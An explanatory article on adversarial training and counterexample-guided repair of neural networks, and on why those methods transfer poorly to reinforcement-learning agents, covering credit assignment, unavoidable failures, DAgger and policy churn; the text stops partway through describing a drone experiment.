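# Why adversarial training on fixed datasets transfers poorly to deep reinforcement learning agents, and how unsafe agents are repaired instead

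## Adversarial training and repair when the data are given

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it stops failing on them. Researchers developed it for models that turn one input into one answer, such as a classifier that names the object in an image. The method more or less consists of adding the bad cases to the training data and training again, which works reasonably well for a classifier. Reinforcement learning produces an agent, which takes one action after another and learns from the rewards that follow. When a trained agent behaves unsafely, for example by driving a simulated car into the vehicle ahead, retraining it with the bad cases added tends to work badly.

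### The worst case near each example

Supervised learning starts with a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a correct answer y, called its label. A loss function L measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example, and training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. A model with a low average loss can still fail on inputs that someone has altered on purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction most increased the loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

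Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a defence against such changes ought to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big)$$

In the formula, S is the set of changes an attacker may make, for instance any change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. For a single example, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause. The expectation averages these worst-case losses over examples drawn from the data distribution D, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make this average as small as possible. Training alternates between searching for the worst change to each example and updating the parameters on the altered inputs.

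A classifier with two input coordinates can illustrate one full round of adversarial training. Its weights are (2, −1), so its score is twice the first coordinate minus the second, and it outputs "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (1, 1), labelled positive, scores 1 and is classified correctly. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.4, the most damaging change lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The result is (0.6, 1.4), which scores 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and is classified as "negative". Adversarial training assumes that such a small change does not affect the correct label, so the altered input is still labelled "positive" and can be used for training immediately. One gradient step of size 1 on the logistic loss moves the weights to about (2.33, −0.23), and the worst score within the same limits rises from −0.2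 to about 1.08.

In a linear model, the signs of the weights give the worst change exactly. Deep networks have no such shortcut, so the worst change has to be searched for. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the allowed range, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step leaves that range, and repeats. For handwritten digits they took 40 steps of 0.01, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3. To check whether the search was settling on weak attacks, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

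The outer update treats the altered input as an ordinary training example and follows the gradient of the loss there, ignoring that a change in the parameters would also change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the functions are smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

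Early results were encouraging on easy data. A digit classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% on images altered by a single gradient step. After adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against the strongest attack in the test. On small colour photographs, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. In the same experiments, small networks trained against a strong attack learned only to give the same answer to every image. Networks trained against a weak attack, a single large gradient step, overfitted to it and had no resistance to the multi-step version.

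Goodfellow and colleagues liken adversarial training to a scheme in which people label new points that the model selects, except that each altered input takes its label from a nearby point instead of from a person. They also recomputed the altered inputs throughout training so that they kept causing errors in the current version of the model. The dataset is "fixed" in the sense that the original inputs and labels don't change, and every altered input lies a short distance from an original one.

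### Repair as a search for counterexamples

Adversarial training lowers a model's average loss, but people who certify systems need a requirement to hold for every input in some range. Repair is meant to achieve this by changing an already trained model until it meets the requirement, while preserving its performance on its original task.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. Each network reads five sensor values and scores five possible instructions, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. One requirement is that "clear of conflict", which means carry on as before, must never have the highest, and therefore worst, score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. A satisfaction function assigns a number to the network's output that is negative exactly when the output violates the requirement.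 Here, it subtracts the score for "clear of conflict" from the highest of the other four scores. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.9 and the highest of the rest is 0.6, the result is −0.3, so the output violates the requirement. An input that produces a negative result is called a counterexample.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state the repair problem as constrained optimisation:

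$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad f_{\text{sat}}(\text{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X$$

Here X is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, f with the subscript "sat" is the satisfaction function, and J measures how much performance the repair costs, for example through the training loss or the distance from the old parameters. Mądry's formula lets a bad result on one input trade off against good results on others. This one does not, and the price is an infinite number of constraints, one for each point in X. Counterexample-guided repair deals with them a few at a time:

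1. Find parameters that minimise J while satisfying the constraint at every counterexample on a list. The list starts empty.
2. Search X for an input at which the new model violates the requirement.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and go back to step 1. If there is none, stop.

Old counterexamples stay on the list, so a later fix cannot quietly bring an earlier failure back.

A falsifier, such as projected gradient descent, searches for counterexamples quickly but may miss some. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the model is proven safe. An optimal verifier returns the worst violation in X, while an early-exit verifier stops at the first violation it finds.

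Proofs of this kind are still hard to obtain. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on benchmarks that included the ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, and an image classifier with 138 million. The organisers gave ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. For inputs very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, the verdict can depend on which software runs the network, so the organisers had to specify a software version to make results reproducible.

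### Whether the loop ends

When the loop stops with the verifier's approval, the final parameters are optimal, at least locally. They are the best parameters for the constraints on the list and also satisfy all the others, and adding constraints can never make a better solution available. But X contains infinitely many points, and nothing so far rules out that the loop keeps finding new counterexamples forever.

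For some simple models, Boetius and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds no new violations. If the model is linear in its input, as in linear regression, and must meet a linear requirement over a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, the worst violation is always at a corner. Once a corner is on the list, every later version of the model has to meet the requirement there, so each corner can come up as a violation only once. A similar argument covers single neurons of the common types, including linear classifiers, over box-shaped regions, provided the search picks a corner when several points are equally bad.

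Because this proof shows that only the corners matter, one can also write down all the constraints at the start and solve the problem in a single pass. On a set of small regression models for database lookup, this direct method met the stricter of two error limits in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing repair loops. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, up to a small numerical margin, so the loops failed on some models that could have been repaired.

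Boetius and colleagues also prove that repair may not terminate in two settings, one of which is an unbounded set of inputs. Their simplest example has a single parameter θ. If θ is zero or more, it passes the test at input x only when θ is at least x + 1. If θ is −1 or less, it passes at every input. The performance measure favours values of zero or more, so the repair step raises θ past the latest counterexample. The verifier then finds a larger x, and both θ and x grow forever, although the true solution is θ = −1.

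The other disproof concerns early-exit verifiers, and it works even for a trivial model with a bounded input. Let the output be θ − x, where x ranges from 0 to 1, and require the output never to be negative. The smallest safe value is θ = 1, and an optimal verifier leads to it in one repair step by returning x = 1. An early-exit verifier may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, each a real violation. If each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest violation, θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches a safe value.

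The question stayed open for neural networks with a bounded set of inputs, the case that people care about most, which falls between these results. The argument from corners fails here because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and moves when the parameters change. The construction in which everything grows without limit doesn't work either, because the inputs are bounded.

In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, no repair appeared to loop endlessly. They repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks, a small digit classifier against 50 separate groups of images, and some smaller models. With the early-exit verifier, which is theoretically inferior, they succeeded on every ACAS Xu and digit case. With the optimal verifier, they succeeded on about 82% of the ACAS Xu cases and 96% of the digit cases, and the rest reached a three-hour time limit. Every failed repair either ran out of time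 or could not remove the counterexamples already found. The repairs did little damage, and in the median case a repaired ACAS Xu network agreed with the original on 99.6% of a large grid of inputs. However, these networks are small, and each digit repair covered only 25 training images, a size that Boetius and colleagues themselves call practically irrelevant.

Their results on falsifiers were mixed. In 70% of the digit repairs, the fastest approach was to start with a gradient-based falsifier and call the verifier only when the falsifier found no counterexample. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same falsifier generally found none, even though every network was known to violate its requirement, so a weak tool's failure to find a counterexample is poor evidence of safety.

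Later work gets firmer guarantees by restricting the model. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repairs controllers that divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. It proves that the repair procedure always stops when there are finitely many cells, candidate actions and time steps, though the procedure may return "unknown" instead of a repaired controller. The paper remarks that methods that fine-tune a network give up any such guarantee. There is probably no efficient way to repair networks in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network safe. When the parameters are restricted to a finite grid, this problem falls into a complexity class one level above NP, which covers deciding whether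 some choice works against every possible input. The paper conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in that class.

### What the method takes for granted

Both adversarial training and counterexample-guided repair lean on features of the supervised setting that are easy to overlook because they are always there.

When the data are given, the inputs don't depend on the network. A photograph of a 7 stays the same when the network changes, so a counterexample found in round three is still a valid test in round thirty. The proof from corners depends on this, because a list of constraints converges on a solution only if the earlier constraints remain valid.

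There is also a known correct answer, or at least a known test for one. Adversarial training copies its labels from nearby examples. A repair method that retrains on more distant counterexamples needs another source of labels, and *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) notes that this may mean collecting more data. A satisfaction function requires less information, since it only has to distinguish acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, but someone must be able to write it as a condition on the output. The same paper points out that repair methods with provable guarantees have dealt only with explicit conditions of that kind. "This score must not be the highest" qualifies, but "the robot must not hit anything" does not, because it is a condition on what happens after the output.

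Checking an output takes very little computation. For an ACAS Xu network, it takes one evaluation of the network and a subtraction, so a repair algorithm can do it millions of times.

Finally, there is usually a gradient from the check to the parameters. The satisfaction function depends on the output, which depends on the weights, so backpropagation can compute how to change each weight to reduce a violation. This can fail even in the supervised setting. In the example where θ grows without limit, the violations lie on a flat stretch of the satisfaction function, and Boetius and colleagues observe that gradient-based repair could not remove a single counterexample there.

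### Agents, policies and trajectories

A toy car heading for a wall can illustrate a few more terms from reinforcement learning. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the pair (distance to the wall, speed). At each step the agent takes an *action*, which is either to hold the speed or to brake, reducing the speed by 1. The car then moves forward by its current speed, which gives the next state. A *policy* is the function that picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, but the toy car uses a simple rule, which is to hold until the distance is 3 or less and then brake.

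Start the car at (6, 3). It holds and reaches (3, 3), brakes and reaches (1, 2), brakes again and reaches (0, 1), and with a last touch of the brake stands still at (0, 0). That sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. Each step also earns a reward, and the *return* adds the rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

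With one point per unit of distance covered and γ = 0.9, the return is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, so (6, 3) has value 5.61. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

Safety is separate from return. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, define it through a *safe set* of states, and call a trajectory safe if it never leaves that set. For the car, the safe states are those with a distance of zero or more, so the distance itself can serve as the satisfaction function. The safety value of a starting state is the function's lowest value along the trajectory. From (6, 3) the safety value is 0, which is just safe. From (5, 3) the same policy takes the car through (2, 3) and (0, 2) to (−1, 1), which is inside the wall,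 so the safety value is −1. For an agent, a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state, so (5, 3) is a counterexample.

The repair problem for an agent then looks reassuringly familiar:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big(G(\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta))\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \tau(s_0,\pi_\theta)\ \text{safe for all } s_0 \in S_0$$

S₀ is the set of possible starting states, π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and τ is the trajectory it produces from a given starting state. As before, there is a performance measure and a requirement that must hold for every input in a set, and one could run the same loop of finding counterexamples and removing them.

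The two versions differ in τ. The classifier's constraint applies to a single output, while the agent's applies to everything that follows from a series of outputs, and the policy helps produce all the later inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which tested attacks that alter what an agent sees, draws the same contrast about training. Supervised learning processes a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the examples accumulate during training, and even the random numbers that initialise the network affect which states the agent later encounters.

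Boetius and Leue name two practical consequences that led them to replace the exact check with a learned estimate of safety. First, checking whether a parameter change has removed a counterexample now requires simulating the environment from that starting state. Second, the gradient of the trajectory's safety with respect to the parameters has to pass through the policy once per time step, so it is liable to explode. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.5, twenty steps magnify it more than three thousand times.

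The check also gives a single number for the whole trajectory. A safety value of −1 from (5, 3) means the toy car hits the wall, but we can't tell from it which of the car's three actions was wrong.

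## Why a single action is hard to label safe or unsafe

The record of a run shows that the agent failed, but the mistake may have come many steps before the end, and the record doesn't contain the action that would have prevented the failure.

### A car that brakes too late

A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/10 = 40 m. A trained policy holds this speed until the wall is 30 m away and then brakes as hard as possible. Over 30 m of braking, the square of the speed falls by 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

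If the policy picks an action ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between decisions until it starts to brake. Some of those decisions matter much more than others:

| Distance to the wall | Action | Impact speed under this policy | Lowest impact speed under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | hold | 10 m/s | 0 (stops in time) |
| 40 m | hold | 10 m/s | 0 (stops in time) |
| 38 m | hold | 10 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
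| 34 m | hold | 10 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| 30 m | brake fully | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 20 m | brake fully | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

Adding the states just before the crash to the training data, which is the natural way to apply adversarial training here, doesn't help because the policy already brakes fully in the last 30 m, and that is the best it can do. The mistake came earlier, when the policy held its speed at the 40 m mark. One step later, no policy can stop the car in time, although holding the speed for a few more steps raises the impact speed from 4.5 to 10 m/s.

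Braking at 40 m is safe only if the car keeps braking. Training on labels that mark "hold" at 40 m as unsafe and "brake" as safe might change only that decision. The car would then slow to 19.5 m/s, the old policy would go back to holding, and the car would hit the wall only slightly slower than before.

At 60 m, the right label for "hold" depends on what the agent does next. Holding is safe if the car brakes fully a second later, but it leads to a crash if the car follows the existing policy. Braking gently, at 3.3 m/s², would also stop the car just in time, so more than one action can be correct at this distance.

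Credit assignment is the general problem of linking outcomes to the actions that caused them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as a longstanding challenge, because feedback in most decision problems is noisy, arrives late and reveals little about causes.

### Finding the decision that mattered

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bugs from faults. A *bug* is a state from which the policy fails although some other policy would stay safe. A *fault* is a decision that can take the agent from a state where a safe policy exists to one where none does. For the braking car, every state from the start of the run to the 40 m mark is a bug, and the only fault is holding at 40 m. In the paper's own example, a car accelerates towards a wall,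 and the state where it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug.

They looked for faults in small neural-network policies on planning and control tasks, such as a truck that must not drive past the end of a line. Their program worked backwards through each unsafe run, checking at every state whether a safe policy existed from there. It found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost always exactly one. Even so, for a considerable share of the bugs, every policy that departed from the original only once per run was still unsafe.

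An agent may never reach its goal even though none of its individual decisions is faulty. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser et al., 2022) describes what amounts to two rooms, each with its own exit, connected by a door. If the policy always takes the connecting door, the agent walks back and forth forever. But no single choice rules out success, because the agent could still leave through the next room's exit.

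Jain and colleagues had an exact model of each task. Without one, researchers can still restart the agent from points along a failed run and count how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for a language-model agent that repairs real software. For 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the exact state of the computer after selected steps and let the agent continue from there many times. They also had four language models read the runs and mark the first mistake, the usual way to find where such an agent went wrong.

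The judges marked 162 steps. At about two thirds of them, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all, and only 7 marks were at the step where it fell most. The two newest judges also found a "mistake" in 8 out of 10 successful runs. A human with a background in software engineering did little better at locating the loss. Of the ten marked steps that Shen and colleagues checked, five showed no drop. The biggest drop typically came just over a quarter of the way through the run, often when the agent had only read a file and settled on a wrong diagnosis. A reader tends to notice the problem later, when the agent writes the wrong idea into the code.

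In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so labeling one action as the wrong one would have been somewhat arbitrary. The measurements took about 331 restarts per failed run, yet when Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Their curves also describe only this agent's prospects, and a better agent might recover from a position that this one always loses.

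### The constraint on whole trajectories

If labels for single actions are so hard to get, one could do without them and constrain the whole trajectory. For a list Sᶜ of known counterexamples, the repair problem of Boetius and Leue becomes:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big(G(\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta))\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \min_{0\le t\le T} c(s_t)\ge 0\;\text{ for every } s_0\in S^c$$

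Here c is the satisfaction function and T is the length of the run. The next state is s_{t+1} = P(s_t, π_θ(s_t)), where P is the environment's response to an action. The minimum is the safety value of the starting state, so every trajectory from a known counterexample has to stay safe throughout. The problem looks manageable because the list of counterexamples is finite and no action needs a label.

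Checking the constraint requires many simulations. If an optimiser tries 10,000 parameter settings on 100 counterexamples, and each run lasts 200 steps, the search takes 200 million simulated steps. For a requirement on single outputs, like those for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the same search takes one million evaluations of a small network. Boetius and Leue assume that the environment always responds in the same way to the same action. If the response is partly random, each counterexample needs several runs, and the result is still only an estimate.

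The other obstacle is the gradient, which has to pass through the policy at every step. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, work out what this does to derivatives in any system that applies the same function again and again. For the last state of a trajectory, their result amounts to:

$$\frac{d s_T}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T} J_i\Big)\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial\theta}$$

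The last term is the direct effect of the parameters at step k. Each J is a matrix that describes how a small change in one state carries over to the next, including the policy's reaction to it. The product runs from the latest step back to the earliest. Over 200 steps, a change that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step becomes about 190 million times larger, while one that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size. Early decisions, which are often the ones that need fixing, have the longest products.

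Boetius and Leue give these reasons without testing them, but Metz and colleagues ran experiments on the gradient. They trained a policy for a simulated four-legged robot by differentiating through the physics. Over a few steps, the loss varied smoothly with the policy's parameters, but over longer runs it became extremely sensitive to them. Averaging over the policy's random choices smoothed the loss again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the run, so averaging enough samples to cancel it out soon becomes infeasible. Comparing the outcomes of slightly different parameters, without using derivatives, sometimes works better, but this method scales poorly to large numbers of parameters. Contacts between bodies are a common source of the instability, and a simulation without them can be quite stable.

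One remedy is to differentiate through short windows only. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) describes using a learned value function to estimate what happens after the window. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) also uses short horizons, to train a walking robot. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to only 6.7. But if the window opens when the braking car is 40 m from the wall, it closes two seconds later, half a second before the crash. The learned function then has to predict the crash. Boetius and Leue's own solution, a safety critic, depends on a similar prediction.

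### Failures with no correct action

If a test starts the car at 20 m/s only 30 m from the wall, even a perfect driver crashes. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state *viable* if some policy can stay safe from there forever, and *irrecoverable* if it is still safe but no policy can stay safe from there. So it isn't enough to forbid unsafe states one step at a time. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, the agent may reach a state where it hasn't failed yet but can no longer obey the rule. In an environment with randomness, the boundary between viable and irrecoverable states is partly a choice. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy stays safe with a chosen probability for a chosen number of steps.

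An irrecoverable starting state, from which every policy fails, can block a repair completely. Once it is on the list of counterexamples, no parameters satisfy the constraint, so the step that removes counterexamples never finishes. An optimiser that only penalises violations would keep going, but the penalty could never reach zero. Trying to reduce it might well damage the policy's behaviour elsewhere, because the same weights control the actions in all states. However, wrongly dismissing a failure as unavoidable leaves a real defect in place, so someone has to determine whether the failure was avoidable before using the case for repair.

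Such cases are not rare. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, tested a rule-based driving program at simulated intersections. After each collision, they went back two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of the program. If none prevented the collision, they handed the car to a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. They classified 134 of the 511 collisions (about a quarter) as unavoidable, and the share ranged from 10% to 48% depending on the scene and the other drivers. In some of these collisions, another simulated car had left its course and headed straight for the one being tested.

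These counts depend heavily on how far back from the crash the test starts. The simulated cars had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds were enough to stop. The car in the braking example needs four seconds. Two seconds before its crash, it is exactly 30 m from the wall, and the same test would classify a plainly avoidable crash as unavoidable.

One policy that succeeds from the same state is enough to show that a failure was avoidable, but showing that it was unavoidable requires ruling out every policy. Steinmetz and colleagues note that deciding whether a failure was avoidable is, in general, at least as hard as planning, and that people have most reason to train a policy where planning is infeasible. Practical tests therefore tend to confirm only some of the avoidable failures. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), compare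 a failure with a harder version of the same situation. If a policy crashes on a quiet highway but gets through with more cars on the road, the crash was avoidable, since the same driving would have worked with less traffic. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026) uses policies saved during training, any of which may do better from the state being tested.

As a rough test, *Leave no Trace* (2017) treats a state as irreversible when a policy trained to return the agent to a safe starting state has failed a set number of times. The test can be wrong because the policy may not be good enough yet. Allowing more attempts reduces such errors, but an agent that really is stuck then wastes more time.

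### When labels are easier to get

Labelling is much easier when consequences follow quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps. A perfect planner that looks at least that far ahead can avoid both. For the car, at speeds up to 20 m/s, that number is 40 steps, or four seconds. A factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 45 over 40 steps, compared with about 190 million over 200 steps.

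Sometimes a requirement on trajectories can be turned into a requirement on single outputs. For the car, the rule could be to brake fully whenever the distance to the wall is less than the stopping distance plus 2 m, the farthest the car can travel between decisions. A satisfaction function can check this rule without simulation, and a supervised repair method can use that function directly. But whoever writes the rule has to know how the car brakes, and most tasks don't have such a simple formula.

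A known model of the environment also helps. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, searches through the model confirmed most avoidable failures in a fraction of a second, though proving that no safe policy exists took longer in the hard cases. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that the most effective of these searches can take time exponential in the size of the state space. It gives an alternative that is about as fast on the easy problems and takes at most polynomial time. However, the state space itself grows very quickly as a task gets more complicated.

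An expert can supply some of the missing labels. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses binary search to label the states along a trajectory as reversible or irreversible. An agent can't get back from an irreversible state, so there is only one boundary to find, and the expert answers about eight questions for a run of 200 steps. An expert may also be able to say what the agent should have done, and some repair methods train on such corrections. Both depend on the expert recognising the boundary. An experienced driver can probably judge a braking distance, but the human annotator in Shen and colleagues' study often marked a step at which the agent had lost nothing.

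## Why stored examples go out of date when the agent changes

Suppose someone finds the right labels for the braking car, and a repair makes it start braking 42 m from the wall. At 30 m, the repaired car is moving at 16.7 m/s, but every stored example from that distance shows it at 20 m/s because the old policy never slowed down earlier. The repaired car has to keep braking to stop in time, but the stored examples don't include the states where it must do so.

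A counterexample's starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains a valid test after a repair. The policy's actions determine the states recorded after that, so each update changes which states the next version reaches and has to be safe in.

### How errors compound on an expert's data

The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions instead of seeking reward. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that training on the expert's data alone can produce a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps in a run.

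Let the horizon be T, and let the learner disagree with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. As long as the learner has agreed with the expert at every step, it is still in a state that the expert could have reached, where the error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one disagreement during the run is therefore at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the learner may be in states that the data don't cover, where nothing limits its errors, and the rest of the run can cost up to T. Multiplying the two gives

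$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert's policy.

A classifier with an error rate of 0.01 averages one mistake in 100 separate images. For a learner with the same error rate and a horizon of 100, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 bad steps, the most a run can have. Real outcomes are usually better. If a single mistake spoils every later step, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. But that number can still grow almost with the square of the horizon. With an error rate of 0.001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 raises the expected number of bad steps from 4.9 to 18.8, almost fourfold.

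In a common failure of self-driving cars, one mistake leads to the next. Human drivers who are braking now were nearly always braking a moment ago, so a network that receives its own previous action as input can predict the expert very well by repeating that action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when such a network brakes by mistake, the braking becomes part of its next input and the car keeps braking. This problem does not show up in the error rate on the expert's recordings.

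### Corrections in the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting labels where the learner actually goes. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first learner on the recordings.
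2. Run the learner, and have the expert name the action they would have taken in each state it reaches.
3. Add these labelled states to the dataset, train a new learner on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After the last round, DAgger keeps the version that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, imagine that the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the expert finishes it. Now let the learner control one more step before the expert takes over. If the two agree on that step, nothing changes. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such steps, so

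$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, so the method needs on-policy data. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 if a wrong action sets the learner back by at most one step, and 5 if recovery takes up to five steps. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is about 100, and the bound is 100 again.

For the braking car, holding for one more step is harmless at 60 m but makes a crash certain at 40 m. DAgger would still collect the expert's "brake" label at 40 m, but if the agent held there even after training on that label, it would crash just as before.

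The guarantee applies only to the best version in the sequence, needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and assumes a strongly convex loss, an assumption that training a deep network does not meet. Its error rate is the lowest that a single policy can achieve on all the collected states together. These states are more varied than the expert's, so they may be harder to fit.

Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space, adding about 1,000 examples per lap. With only the expert's laps, the kart fell off as often after 20 laps as at the start, because the laps were all alike and never showed a recovery. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained on its runs got stuck whenever it ended up right next to one. DAgger's later rounds included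 those positions, and the learner learned to get free from them. The linear models in these tests probably couldn't have copied their experts exactly, which made errors, and hence their compounding, hard to avoid.

### Unsafe regions that move

Retraining can also change what an agent does in states where no change was intended. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mapped where trained agents were unsafe and how the map changed. Their main test was a small grid world in which an agent receives a noisy reading of its position, four obstacle sensors and the location of its target. The agent must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors detect.

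The verifier ProVe passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and computes bounds on each output. If the bounds don't settle whether the range is safe, it splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again. It then adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces to calculate the percentage of the input space in which the agent breaks the rule. In ordinary tests of about 120,000 actions each, none of 25 agents hit an obstacle. ProVe still found unsafe inputs for every random seed, and agents started near those inputs collided in about 1 to 2% of runs.

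Corsi and colleagues also compared snapshots of an agent taken 20 updates apart near the end of training, when its performance had levelled off. Over 60 updates, the unsafe share of one cell near the bottom left of the grid fell by more than half, while that of a cell near the upper right rose about tenfold. ProVe covered the same input space each time, so these shifts came from changes in the network, not from the agent visiting new places. They conclude that removing one unsafe region may open others, possibly indefinitely, even if no attacker is adapting to the agent. However, they observed only ordinary training and did not test this by repairing a region.

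Inputs that made one agent fail were also a poor test of other agents. On a robot navigation task, agents collided in 17 to 23% of runs that started near their own unsafe inputs. When four of these agents started near the unsafe inputs of a fifth, trained in the same way from a different random seed, they collided in only 1 to 3% of runs, about as often as usual. In contrast, Huang and colleagues found that small changes to game images, designed to mislead one agent, often misled others trained on the same game. Stored attacks of that type may therefore stay useful longer than stored unsafe states.

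A possible cause of the moving regions is churn, the rapid change in an agent's chosen actions during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) examines agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the highest. In a typical run, a single gradient update, computed from 32 recorded steps, changed the chosen action in roughly 10% of all states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Over a full training run, the agent changes its choice about a million times per state, whereas a digit classifier changes its answer for the average image about ten times. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn by its effect on states outside the training batch, where a repair should change nothing.

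Much of this churn doesn't affect the score. In the game Pong, about 5% of the agent's choices still changed with each update after performance had stopped improving. But a safety failure often results from a single decision, so a change that doesn't affect the average score can still cause a crash.

### Repairs that depend on the rest of the flight

A drone experiment from November 2026 measured how well stored repairs hold up as the policy changes. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to fly simulated drones to a target described in words. Each round of their method has three steps:

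1. The current policy flies 7,611 training routes. The program saves the simulator's state 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions before each failure, and draws 2,400 of these saved points at random.
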